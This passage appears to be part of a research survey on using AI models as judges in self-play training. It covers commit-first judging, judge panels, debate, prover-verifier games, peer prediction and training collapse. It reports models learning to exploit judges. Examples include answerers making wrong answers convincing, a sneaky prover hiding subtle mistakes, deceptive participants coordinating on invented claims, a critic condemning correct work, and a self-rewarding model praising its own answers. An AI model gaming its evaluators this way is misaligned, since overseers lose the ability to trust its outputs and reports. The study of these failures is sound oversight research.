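With written reasoning, the effect was much weaker. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, it didn't appear, and the judge slightly understated accuracy. But a judge can miss many mistakes even when the gap is small. The judge in the third row still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, and the gap was small only because few answers were wrong.

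This matters for games with an asker, because the asker's questions usually get harder as the answerer improves. If the answerer's accuracy stays near 0.5, the ceiling does too, however capable the model becomes. Zhou's experiment used a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't test this.

The effect also varied between model families. It was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers. With Gemma-3-12B as both answerer and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the three runs where the pass rate rose.

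### Larger judges and panels

One possible remedy is a better judge, or one unlike the model in training. Zhou had several other models grade the answers the 4B model gave before and after self-play. The figures below come from the mildest run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Correct answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the answerer's own model) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
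| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% | 64% |

Although the answerer trained only against its own judgments, every other judge accepted more of its wrong answers after training. Llama accepted fewer than the rest, mainly because it rejected more answers overall, including correct ones. A panel of three judges who all had to agree was hardly stricter than Llama alone, and accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average over the three runs.

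A panel works best when its members make unrelated mistakes. Suppose that half of the wrong answers look convincing and half look careless, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the careless ones. Each judge accepts 50% of the wrong answers overall. All three accept 73% of the convincing answers and almost none of the careless ones, or about 36% overall, compared with 12.5% if their mistakes were unrelated. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, the panel accepts 73% of them.

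Zhou proves that this problem also affects majority votes and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same surface plausibility, so an answer that looks better to one also looks better to the others. The measured correlations between the judges were moderate, from 0.29 to 0.38. With the same individual acceptance rates but unrelated errors, the judges would still have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers, compared with the actual 55%. Most of the panel's failure therefore came from each judge's high acceptance rate, and the rest from the judges' tendency to accept the same answers.

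Using the panel's verdict as the reward made the problem worse, because the answerer learned to satisfy all three judges at once. Accuracy stayed the same, but the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A 14B judge not used in training accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

Judges can also agree on falsehoods that nobody has trained a model to produce. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of judges without reference texts accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims, 21 of them unanimously. Checking every accepted claim against abstracts of scientific papers reduced the number of false claims accepted from 44 to 2. On CREAK, another collection of claims, the panel accepted only about 3% of the false ones, so the error rate also depends on the subject.

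### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge to solve each problem itself before grading and to reject the answer if it was unsure. The judge could see the answer while solving the problem, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

The remedy that worked, which Zhou calls committing first, differs only in requiring the judge to write down its own final answer before making any comparison. The answerer's reply can stay visible throughout, but it passes only if its answer matches the judge's. With the 4B judge, the false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012. The judge had accepted about 64 of the roughly 90 wrong answers in the test and now accepted about one. A stricter version, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the reply, gave similar results on all 1,319 test questions, accepting about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

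A simple bound explains why. Suppose that the correct answer is 42 and the answerer says 36. A judge that has worked independently accepts 36 only if it also arrived at 36, which can't happen more often than the judge makes a mistake. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should be at most 0.07, and usually lower, because a mistaken judge may get a different wrong number from the one in the reply. The rate of 0.719 is far above this limit, and Zhou infers that seeing the reply influenced the judge's own calculation. The judge may also have skipped the calculation, since it was told to solve the problem but did not have to show its answer.

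Zhou then used the stricter version as the reward in self-play. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the answerer's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

The comparison may also exaggerate the importance of committing first, because some of the improvement may come from the solver's extra reasoning. The 4B model got about 21% of the test questions right as an answerer but 93% as an independent solver, so the solver evidently had room to reason that the answerer lacked. For the Gemma runs, Zhou reports that the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the independent solver, a Qwen3-4B model, had its reasoning switched on and could write 2,048.

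### When the judge makes the same mistake

In ordinary self-play, the answerer and the judge are copies of one model and may work under the same conditions. The judge's committed answer is then effectively a pseudo-label from a single vote, and the answerer earns the reward when both copies make the same mistake. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes a similar failure, in which a model that rewards itself reinforces its own confident mistakes.

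The bound allows for this, because it uses the judge's accuracy on the questions that the answerer gets wrong. Suppose the judge fails 10 of 100 questions and the answerer fails 20, including those 10. The judge is right on 90% of all the questions but on only half of the answerer's 20 failures, so up to half of the wrong answers could pass. Zhou acknowledges that the remedy needs a judge that can solve the task and whose errors are largely independent of the answerer's.

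Zhou's own results on programming problems show that committing first can make a weak judge less accurate. A 1.7B model wrote 16 programs for each problem and a judge chose among them, with no training involved. When the same model judged, the chosen programs passed hidden unit tests only 29% of the time, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate was 0.588. Committing first increased that gap to 0.637, because the judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. With an 8B judge, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227.

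*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the remedy with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded them. Half of a program's score came from the judge and half from unit tests. Sonnet wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and the best two were the starting point for the next round. Gozel counted how many of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed a separate set of hidden tests.

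| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Committing first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the faulty programs merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the line responsible, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. After committing to its own correct solution, the judge no longer gave such programs high scores. In the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, so programs with the same flaw scored well. One of the two runs mostly recovered, but the other ended with programs that passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same score as the judge's solution.

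A larger judge was not always safer. When tested separately, Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the correct solution it committed to may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times. With Haiku as an ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. Neither model solved the duration task. Gozel therefore recommends having a judge attempt the tasks first and checking its solutions against hidden tests, which cost about 15 pence for Opus.

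The experiment has only four tasks, and two of them showed no effect because Sonnet solved them from the start. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges. Gozel found 24 relevant default judges in eight widely used software packages, and none of them commits to an answer first. Nine are told to work step by step with the answer already in view, much like the instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

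### Essays have nothing to match

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only when the answers are short enough to compare. Suppose a judge is asked why the Roman Republic fell and commits to "armies loyal to their generals". If it accepts only essays that name this cause, it will reject a good essay on the ruin of small farmers. If it accepts any essay that seems as good as its own, it is back to judging how plausible an essay seems.

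Matching can fail even on short factual questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection (2026)* points out that comparing a reply with a reference can miss a correct answer that is less specific than the reference or that gives only some of the answers to a question with many. Comparing a reply with a committed answer would have the same problem, and the committed answer might also be wrong.

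Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work. *SCOPE* comes close, because its judge writes the rubric from documents rather than from the essay it will grade. This leaves little room for persuasion when a criterion requires the date 49 BC for the crossing of the Rubicon, but much more when it requires a convincing explanation of the soldiers' loyalty, since the judge still has to decide whether the essay is convincing.

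On matters of taste, the judge may have no correct answer to commit to. Garg (2026) found in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* that models trained to have different characters scored the same stories differently. They favoured stories from their own model family only slightly, so choosing a judge from another family would remove little of this variation.

Zhou also did not test a judge that keeps learning during the game, as J-Zero's judge does, or a debate in which an opponent can point out the error.

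### A reward with no criteria

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) removed even the instruction to judge correctness. Qwen3.5-2B answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, which was used to train it with GRPO. The request for a reward included no criteria. In half of the runs, it also included a statement that the model was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself.

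All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but ended in different personas. Some models described human-like feelings or a love of the universe, one wrote as a Party loyalist, and another wrote strings of hyphenated words. One learned to claim that its answer was complete, well structured and worth "a full Band 10/10". The training did not directly reward the model for choosing high numbers, only for naming a valid one, but any kind of answer that tended to precede a high number still became more common. GRPO compares answers within a group, so small chance differences in early grades could have made the runs diverge, although the experiment didn't isolate this cause.

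Many trained models claimed to be conscious or to have feelings, which the original model always denied. Zhong warns that many of them also answered "Yes" to almost any question, and calls the work mostly a toy project in which most design choices were not tested.

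## Can an opponent or a peer make a weak judge reliable?

The judges in Zhou's experiments read each answer without an opponent to challenge it. If a second player were rewarded for exposing mistakes, the judge might only have to check the mistake that player pointed out. Debate gives the judge such an opponent for every answer, while prover-verifier games use one to train the judge. Peer prediction has no opponent and rewards an answer for helping a model predict what another player will say.

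### Debate as a zero-sum game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue in front of a human judge. Both copies see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information. One copy's win is the other's loss. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

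The judge's verdict determines the winner, as the rules do in Go, so the game works only if honest players tend to win. Irving and colleagues base this expectation on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent, but an opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. Neither player has to lie, because each chooses its own answer.

One of their examples is a dispute over how many prime numbers a range contains. Suppose the first player claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. It must also give a count for each half. The true counts are four and two, so at least one of its counts must be false if they add up to seven. If the player claims four and three, its opponent challenges the range from 9 to 16. The first player then has to split that range as well, and further challenges narrow the error to 13 to 16, then to 15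 to 16, and finally to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and divide 15 by 3. For a range up to a million, about 20 splits would be enough.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two perfect players compete, a judge that can do only fast calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, those whose solutions are quick to check. They present the result as an analogy, since real judges and players are far from perfect.

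The opponent can expose the lie only if it knows which half is wrong, and for a huge range it might have to count the primes itself. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) write in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original scheme assumes the honest player can simulate a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Their new rules let an honest player win with only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest player uses exponentially many.

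The 2018 paper also includes a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the game, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit. The players chose their pixels by searching through possible moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested the game but not self-play training. The liar also couldn't misreport a pixel, whereas a player in a written debate can invent a fact.

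### When nobody can find the flaw

A false argument may be so long or tangled that the honest player can't find the mistake in it. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose an argument for a false conclusion has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither player knows which. The honest player may be sure that the conclusion is false, but it has to choose a step to challenge. If it chooses at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. In the other 99% of debates, the judge checks a sound step and may well side with the false argument.

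Irving and colleagues worry about a judge who can't follow the debate. They imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one player says that the first mistake is on page 1729. The judge might settle this by checking a single inference, even without understanding its terms, but Irving and colleagues admit that this will leave readers uneasy. They also doubt that debate suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence, such as an explanation of the Roman Republic's fall, because a debate follows one line of argument. A player could refute one minor point in a good essay without showing that the essay is wrong as a whole.

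One response is to let a player argue that the question can't be settled within the debate, and to reward it if the judge agrees. This prevents some false verdicts, but a player could also learn to make this argument whenever a question is hard.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what developers would have to show before debate training could support a claim that a system is safe. The system must have become good at the debate game, and being good at the game must imply that it is mostly honest. It must also stay honest in use, and the setting must be able to tolerate some errors. Obfuscated arguments threaten the second condition, because a system could become very good at the game by confusing the judge.

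### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Early experiments with language models gave the players information that the judge lacked. Anthropic's progress update on its work in 2023 describes an experiment that used questions about long stories. Each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. Two copies of a Claude 2 model each argued for an assigned answer without seeing the other's argument. The judge could read only the arguments and the passages they quoted, which a program checked against the story.

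Each player's reward was the logarithm of the odds that the judge gave its side. If the judge gave the first answer a probability of 0.8, the odds were 4 to 1, so its player earned log 4, or about 1.39, and the other player earned −1.39. Training made the arguments more convincing. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the judge was also learning from questions with known answers. For a given judge, stronger players did not clearly improve accuracy.

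In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while the players trained. They used the same kind of question and hid the story from the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human judgments of earlier debates. The players were copies of Llama-3-8B, and each could reply once to the other's opening speech. The model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself before self-play and 67% afterwards. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the players trained.

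To find out what helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a model learns to persuade the judge without an opponent. The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A consultant's case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, read separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Both cases together, neither replying to the other | 75% |
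| A debate | 77% |

Hearing a case for each answer and comparing the two cases accounted for seven of the nine points between the first row and the last. Judgments were also as accurate after debates without replies as after debates with them. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that debate works because players refute each other's lies.

Having an opponent during training did seem to affect what the players learned. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted fewer and repeated themselves more. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned to exploit the trained judge.

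Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might still learn to confuse the judge, and that hiding a story from the judge may be a poor substitute for a gap in reasoning ability. Results on other subjects are less clear. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that debate improved accuracy on every task in a Google DeepMind study, but Arnesen and colleagues say the study did not reproduce the benefit beyond reading comprehension. The two accounts may refer to different comparisons, since Zachary Kenton, who co-led the study, told Quanta that debate may not beat simple baselines on some tasks.

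Both experiments also assigned the sides, so in every debate one player had to defend a wrong answer. The experiments measured whether the judge chose correctly between two given answers. For self-play, it matters more whether the model learns to give better answers itself.

### When the model chooses its own answer

Two experiments from July 2026 measured this. In one, researchers used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3-30B on difficult competition mathematics problems. One copy, the proposer, wrote a solution, and the other, the critic, argued against it. In a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic gave the final response. The judge, usually the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, was given the problem and the debate but not the correct answer, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

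The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training. With the small judge, its final accuracy was between those from training without a critic and training with the true answers. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, all methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already recognise nearly all correct solutions by itself.

The critic, however, learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, whether or not it was right. In the longer version, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then called it wrong in its last turn. After about 50 training steps, the small judge began rejecting many more correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising. This can happen because the training method compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. For example, if a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, and half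 of the solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.06. Correct solutions still score 0.04 above that on average, and wrong ones 0.04 below.

The researchers blame the rules of the game, which reward the critic only for rejection and give it the last word. This critic has to attack even a correct solution, whereas in the original proposal it could have agreed. They suggest penalising false criticism or having both players make their final statements at the same time. They caution that they ran each version only once, put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic, and didn't test a fixed critic.

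The other experiment, by the research group Arcadia Alignment, did include an untrained critic. The group imitated training by selecting the best of many samples, without changing the model. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read a critique and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. To imitate a trained critic, the group selected the critique that lowered this probability the most. To imitate a trained proposer, it selected the solution with the highest probability after that critique.

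Suppose the judge gives a correct program 0.7 and a faulty one 0.8 after ordinary critiques, but 0.6 and 0.1 after the best critiques. The proposer would learn to write the faulty program with ordinary critiques and the correct one with the best critiques. A trained critic should therefore be better than an untrained one.

The 28 problems covered programming (LiveCodeBench), visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal proofs (miniF2F). The judge could read all the text but couldn't run the programs' hidden tests or the proof checker. On the programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's scores while accuracy fell. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further. On the visual puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points even without a critic. On the proofs, a critic helped but a reply made the results worse, and letting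 the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

However, selecting the best critiques did not significantly improve on using ordinary ones. In a quick follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging critique made little difference in most settings. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing the judge several independent critiques, which doesn't require the critic to learn from self-play.

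In one of the published debates, the judge also reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. The proposed formula gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. The judge gave the solution a score of 0.59 after a weak critique that confirmed this number, and 0 after a stronger critique that put the correct number at 4. Arcadia Alignment calls this a successful counterexample, but the correct number is 5, because the first neighbour takes one step to reach and the second takes four more on average. The formula is wrong, but the judge accepted a false calculation as proof of that.

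Arcadia Alignment cautions that the sample of problems is small, the debaters had their reasoning switched off, and selecting samples problem by problem can't reveal a trick that a trained model would learn to use on every problem. It also says a critic might become more useful if the proposer trained for longer and learned to exploit the untrained critic.

### Training the judge against a deceptive prover

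An opponent can also help by giving the judge practice. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a game with two provers and a small judge called the verifier. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover tries to write convincing solutions with subtle mistakes. The verifier learns to tell the two kinds of solution apart using problems with known answers. Over repeated rounds, the sneaky prover looks for mistakes that the current verifier misses, and the next verifier is trained on them.

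The verifier still reads one solution at a time, without comments from an opponent, so the benefit has to come from what it learned in earlier rounds. In the experiments, verifiers from later rounds were better at recognising which of the helpful prover's solutions were correct, even after the researchers adjusted for changes in how many were correct.

To test the verifier further, the researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack it. They counted an attack as successful if 95% of the sneaky prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. This is a stricter test than accuracy on ordinary solutions, because the new provers are trained to find weaknesses that a self-play answerer would also learn to exploit.

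The game needs an answer key to determine whether a convincing solution earns a reward for the helpful prover or the sneaky one, so it can't train a verifier directly on essays about the Roman Republic. A designer could train the verifier on mathematics and then use it on essays, but would have to show that the skill carries over.

### Paying an answer for what it predicts

Peer prediction comes from economics, where researchers use it to get honest reports from people when nobody can check the reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely participant B's answer is, first without seeing participant A's answer and then after reading it. A's score is

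score of A = log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

The score is positive if A's answer made B's easier to predict. A's final score is an average over the other participants and, if there are several, the experts. The players swap roles, so that each is rewarded for what its answer reveals about the others.

Suppose players A and B each explain the fall of the Roman Republic, and B blames armies loyal to their generals. Before reading A's essay, the expert gives B's answer a probability of 1/4. The table shows how A's score depends on its essay, using base-2 logarithms.

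| A's essay | Probability of B's answer afterwards | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how soldiers came to depend on generals for land | 1/2 | +1 |
| Says only that the causes were complex | 1/4 | 0 |
| Blames an imaginary famine | 1/8 | −1 |

A's best essay can name a different cause from B's, and A gets little credit just for agreeing with B. If the expert had already given B's answer a probability of 0.95, A could gain at most 0.07 by raising it to 1, whereas majority voting would give full marks to every matching answer.

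Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering, in which each player reports the answer it believes, is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can expect to gain by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that the players and the expert start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely. A second proof relaxes this assumption for large and varied groups. If two copies of a model share a misconception, both can report it honestly and earn a reward, so the theorem doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes in self-play.

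To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then generated several new answers to each question, scored them by peer prediction and used DPO to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7B model as an ordinary judge. But it had little effect on a normal Llama model, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can make an honest model better informed.

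The expert's size also mattered. The next table shows the correlation between the scores for single answers and their correctness, with participants of 0.5B to 8B parameters. A correlation of 0 means no relationship.

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two larger experts, correct answers tended to score slightly lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can solve the problem itself learns little from the participants' answers, whereas a weak one depends on them. This may explain why small experts work better, but not why the correlation becomes negative. They also note that correlations with right-or-wrong marks tend to be low, and that average scores for whole subjects followed accuracy more closely.

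Self-play would normally use copies of one model in all the roles. In six tests of this kind, one copy answered honestly, another had instructions to deceive, and a third was the expert. The honest answer scored higher on 53% to 74% of the questions, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied widely by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction can score an essay without an answer key, but on this evidence its scores in the humanities are almost useless as a measure of accuracy.

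### Coordinated answers

Players can also earn a reward by coordinating. If both copies blame the Republic's fall on the same invented famine, the expert might give B's answer a probability of 1/1,000 at first and 1/2 after reading A's. A would then earn log₂ 500, or about 9, compared with 1 for the honest essay. An expert that learned to predict the famine would stop rewarding it, but the players could invent something different for each question. The copies may not need to communicate to do this, because the same question can lead both to invent the same thing.

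The proofs don't rule this out, because they cover only a player who deceives alone. In a test with four Llama participants and a 7B expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceptive answers scored higher. A smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, still favoured the honest answers when two participants were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three were. The deceptive participants in this test were only following similar instructions, whereas self-play training would reward any coordination that raised the score. Qiu and colleagues leave protection against such coordination to future research.

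## Why does training collapse, and is a better reward the cure?

Many self-play systems improve for a while and then get worse, sometimes performing far below the model they started from. R-Zero, for example, peaked after a few rounds, while fewer and fewer of its voted answers were right. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that whether training collapsed in its experiments depended mostly on the question filter, which decides which of the asker's questions may be used for training. The paper argues that changing the reward, the usual response to collapse, targets the wrong part of the system.

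### Seven combinations on two tasks

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both asker and answerer for up to 700 steps. In the coding task, as in part of Absolute Zero, the asker writes a Python program with an input and the answerer predicts the output. The other task replaces Python with a small language of 15 operators and two whole-number variables, where ITE(GT(x, y), x, y) means "if x is greater than y, then x, otherwise y". A program that runs produces exactly one whole number, so its output is never ambiguous.

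The researchers varied three things:

- **The filter.** When it is on, a Python program enters the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any readable program enters.
- **The answerer's reward.** An attempt earns either 1 for the true output or the share of the 16 attempts that give the same answer. If four attempts agree, each of them earns 0.25.
- **The asker's reward.** This is 1 minus the pass rate over eight attempts, marked against either the true output or the output that the asker itself claims.

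The table gives the final accuracy on each task. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on coding and 0.53 on the small language.

| Asker's questions marked against | Answerer rewarded for | Filter | Coding | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Asker's claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
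| Asker's claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Asker's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

An answerer rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well on coding as one rewarded for correct answers when the filter was on. Without the filter, every coding run fell below 0.01, even when Python's output determined both rewards.

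### How agreement displaces accuracy

In the coding runs without a filter, the agreement reward rose while accuracy collapsed, as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. Within about 200 steps, the reward exceeded the true accuracy by about 1.0, so the attempts nearly always agreed on a wrong answer.

Pu and colleagues argue that bad questions earn high rewards, and so have a lot of influence on training, because agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous questions. Suppose a program prints a set of words, whose order can change from run to run. No calculation leads to a single right order, so if a stock reply becomes popular, no group of correct attempts competes with it. If the program instead adds up the odd numbers in [3, 4, 7], some attempts will work out 10, which limits agreement on a wrong answer.

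Agreement rewards also led to collapse in the small language, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Without the filter, the training pool could still contain expressions that have no value because they divide by zero. An answerer rewarded for agreement could get full reward on these by always giving the same number, while one rewarded for true outputs would presumably get no reward and learn nothing from them.

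Giving the asker access to the truth made the coding collapse faster. When the answerer was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off, the model reached its false consensus in fewer steps if the asker's questions were marked against Python's output. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They explain that a better-informed asker writes cleaner, more regular programs, on which the answerer's attempts agree sooner. The answerer can't learn from the asker's reward which answer is right, so the cleaner programs only speed up the agreement.

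This finding is less secure than the filter's effect. The explanation fits poorly with the claim that ambiguous questions are the easiest to agree on. Both coding runs ended near zero, so they differ only in how fast they got there. In the small language, the run with the better-informed asker finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

### When the filter leaks

Pu and colleagues then let a random share of the failing programs through the filter. They used the agreement reward and scored the asker against its own claims. The leak rate is the share of failing programs let through, which differs from their share of the training pool. If half of the asker's programs failed, a 5% leak would make failing programs about 5% of what entered the pool, and a 40% leak would make them about 29%.

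With a 5% leak, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy on predicting outputs barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but only 0.004 at 40%. A broader average that included other programming tasks fell less, from 0.619 to 0.329 at 40%, but this was roughly the untrained model's level, so almost all the benefit of training was gone.

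The gap therefore gives an early warning, but measuring it requires the true outputs.

Loosening the filter later didn't help either. After 150 steps with a strict filter, a 5% leak did no visible harm until step 400, but by step 450 accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under the strict filter. Part of this drop may be due to chance, because the run with a 5% leak from the start did much better.

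The strict filter prevented collapse but didn't keep the model learning. Accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as the answerer practised on stored questions, and stopped rising after about step 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the asker's new questions were entering the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the limits on difficulty rather than to the check on whether programs run, and suggest adding outside questions from time to time.

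### Is any reward enough without a filter?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is sufficient for stability and that no reward they tested is sufficient without one. Their results in a small language are an exception to the second claim. Without a filter, the answerers rewarded for true outputs finished at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the untrained score of 0.53, so they learned little but didn't collapse. The test has 150 expressions, which gives each score a standard error of about four points, and even the gains with the filter are modest relative to that error.

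The researchers explain that the language needs no filter because it can't produce an ambiguous output. In Python, the training pool filled with programs whose output depended on details such as the order of a set or the display of decimals, so the marks carried little information. This explains why a model would stop improving, but it doesn't obviously explain why one would fall from 0.14 to almost zero.

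The experiments also covered a narrow range of rewards, and none tested an asker reward that peaks at a pass rate of one half. The asker's reward is highest for questions that are never answered correctly, without the exception that Absolute Zero makes for a pass rate of zero. Programs with unpredictable outputs fit that description, so the reward encouraged the asker to write more of them once the filter was gone.

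In the experiments, training with an ungrounded agreement reward stayed stable as long as the filter was on. These results don't support the claim in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) that training collapses by default when either the filter or the grounding of the reward fails.

The filter is a program that runs the code, so the result still depends on checking, but of the questions instead of the answers. This saves no work in the coding task, because Python has already computed the correct answer by the time the filter admits a program. The finding matters more where it is easier to check that a question is sound than to answer it. A comparable filter for history would presumably require one definite answer, and so would reject "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" along with the defective questions.

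### Invalid questions in mathematics

Mathematical problems in ordinary language can't be run like a program, so R-Zero filters them by how far the answerer's attempts agree. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, decide which were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's filter were valid.

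The filter made things worse because it rejected many valid questions as too easy, while contradictory or ambiguous questions tended to get mixed results across attempts and pass. Based on the two percentages, a valid question was about 0.6 times as likely to pass as an invalid one.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained the same 4B model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in the first set, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the second. The model averaged 46.17 on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 46.54 after training on the first set, and 49.91 after training on the second. Some of the second set's advantage may come from having a stronger model rewrite two fifths of the questions.

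R-Zero's penalty for repetition also missed most of the repetition. By the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of the training questions. The penalty groups questions by shared words, and it split the most common type into 22 clusters. If 44 questions in a batch of 200 are variants of one exercise, the penalty for each is 44/200, or 0.22, when they form a single cluster, but only 0.01 when they are split into 22 clusters of two.

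### R-Quest's two checks

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, adds a check for validity and a check for repetition. The answerer first practises on 1,943 questions from earlier R-Zero runs, which GPT-5.6-Sol has labelled. It earns 1 for a correct answer or for replying "INVALID" to a flawed question, and −0.5 for rejecting a valid one. Self-play then begins, and the answerer checks each new question nine times. If u is the share of checks that reject the question, and s is the share of ten later attempts that give the most common answer, the asker earns

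- 1/2 − u if more than half of the checks reject the question;
- 0 if the question passes but repeats another question's type;
- the smaller of s and 1 − s otherwise.

A question that seven of the nine checks reject earns about −0.28, while a valid, new question on which half the attempts agree earns 0.5. The answerer also does not train on rejected questions.

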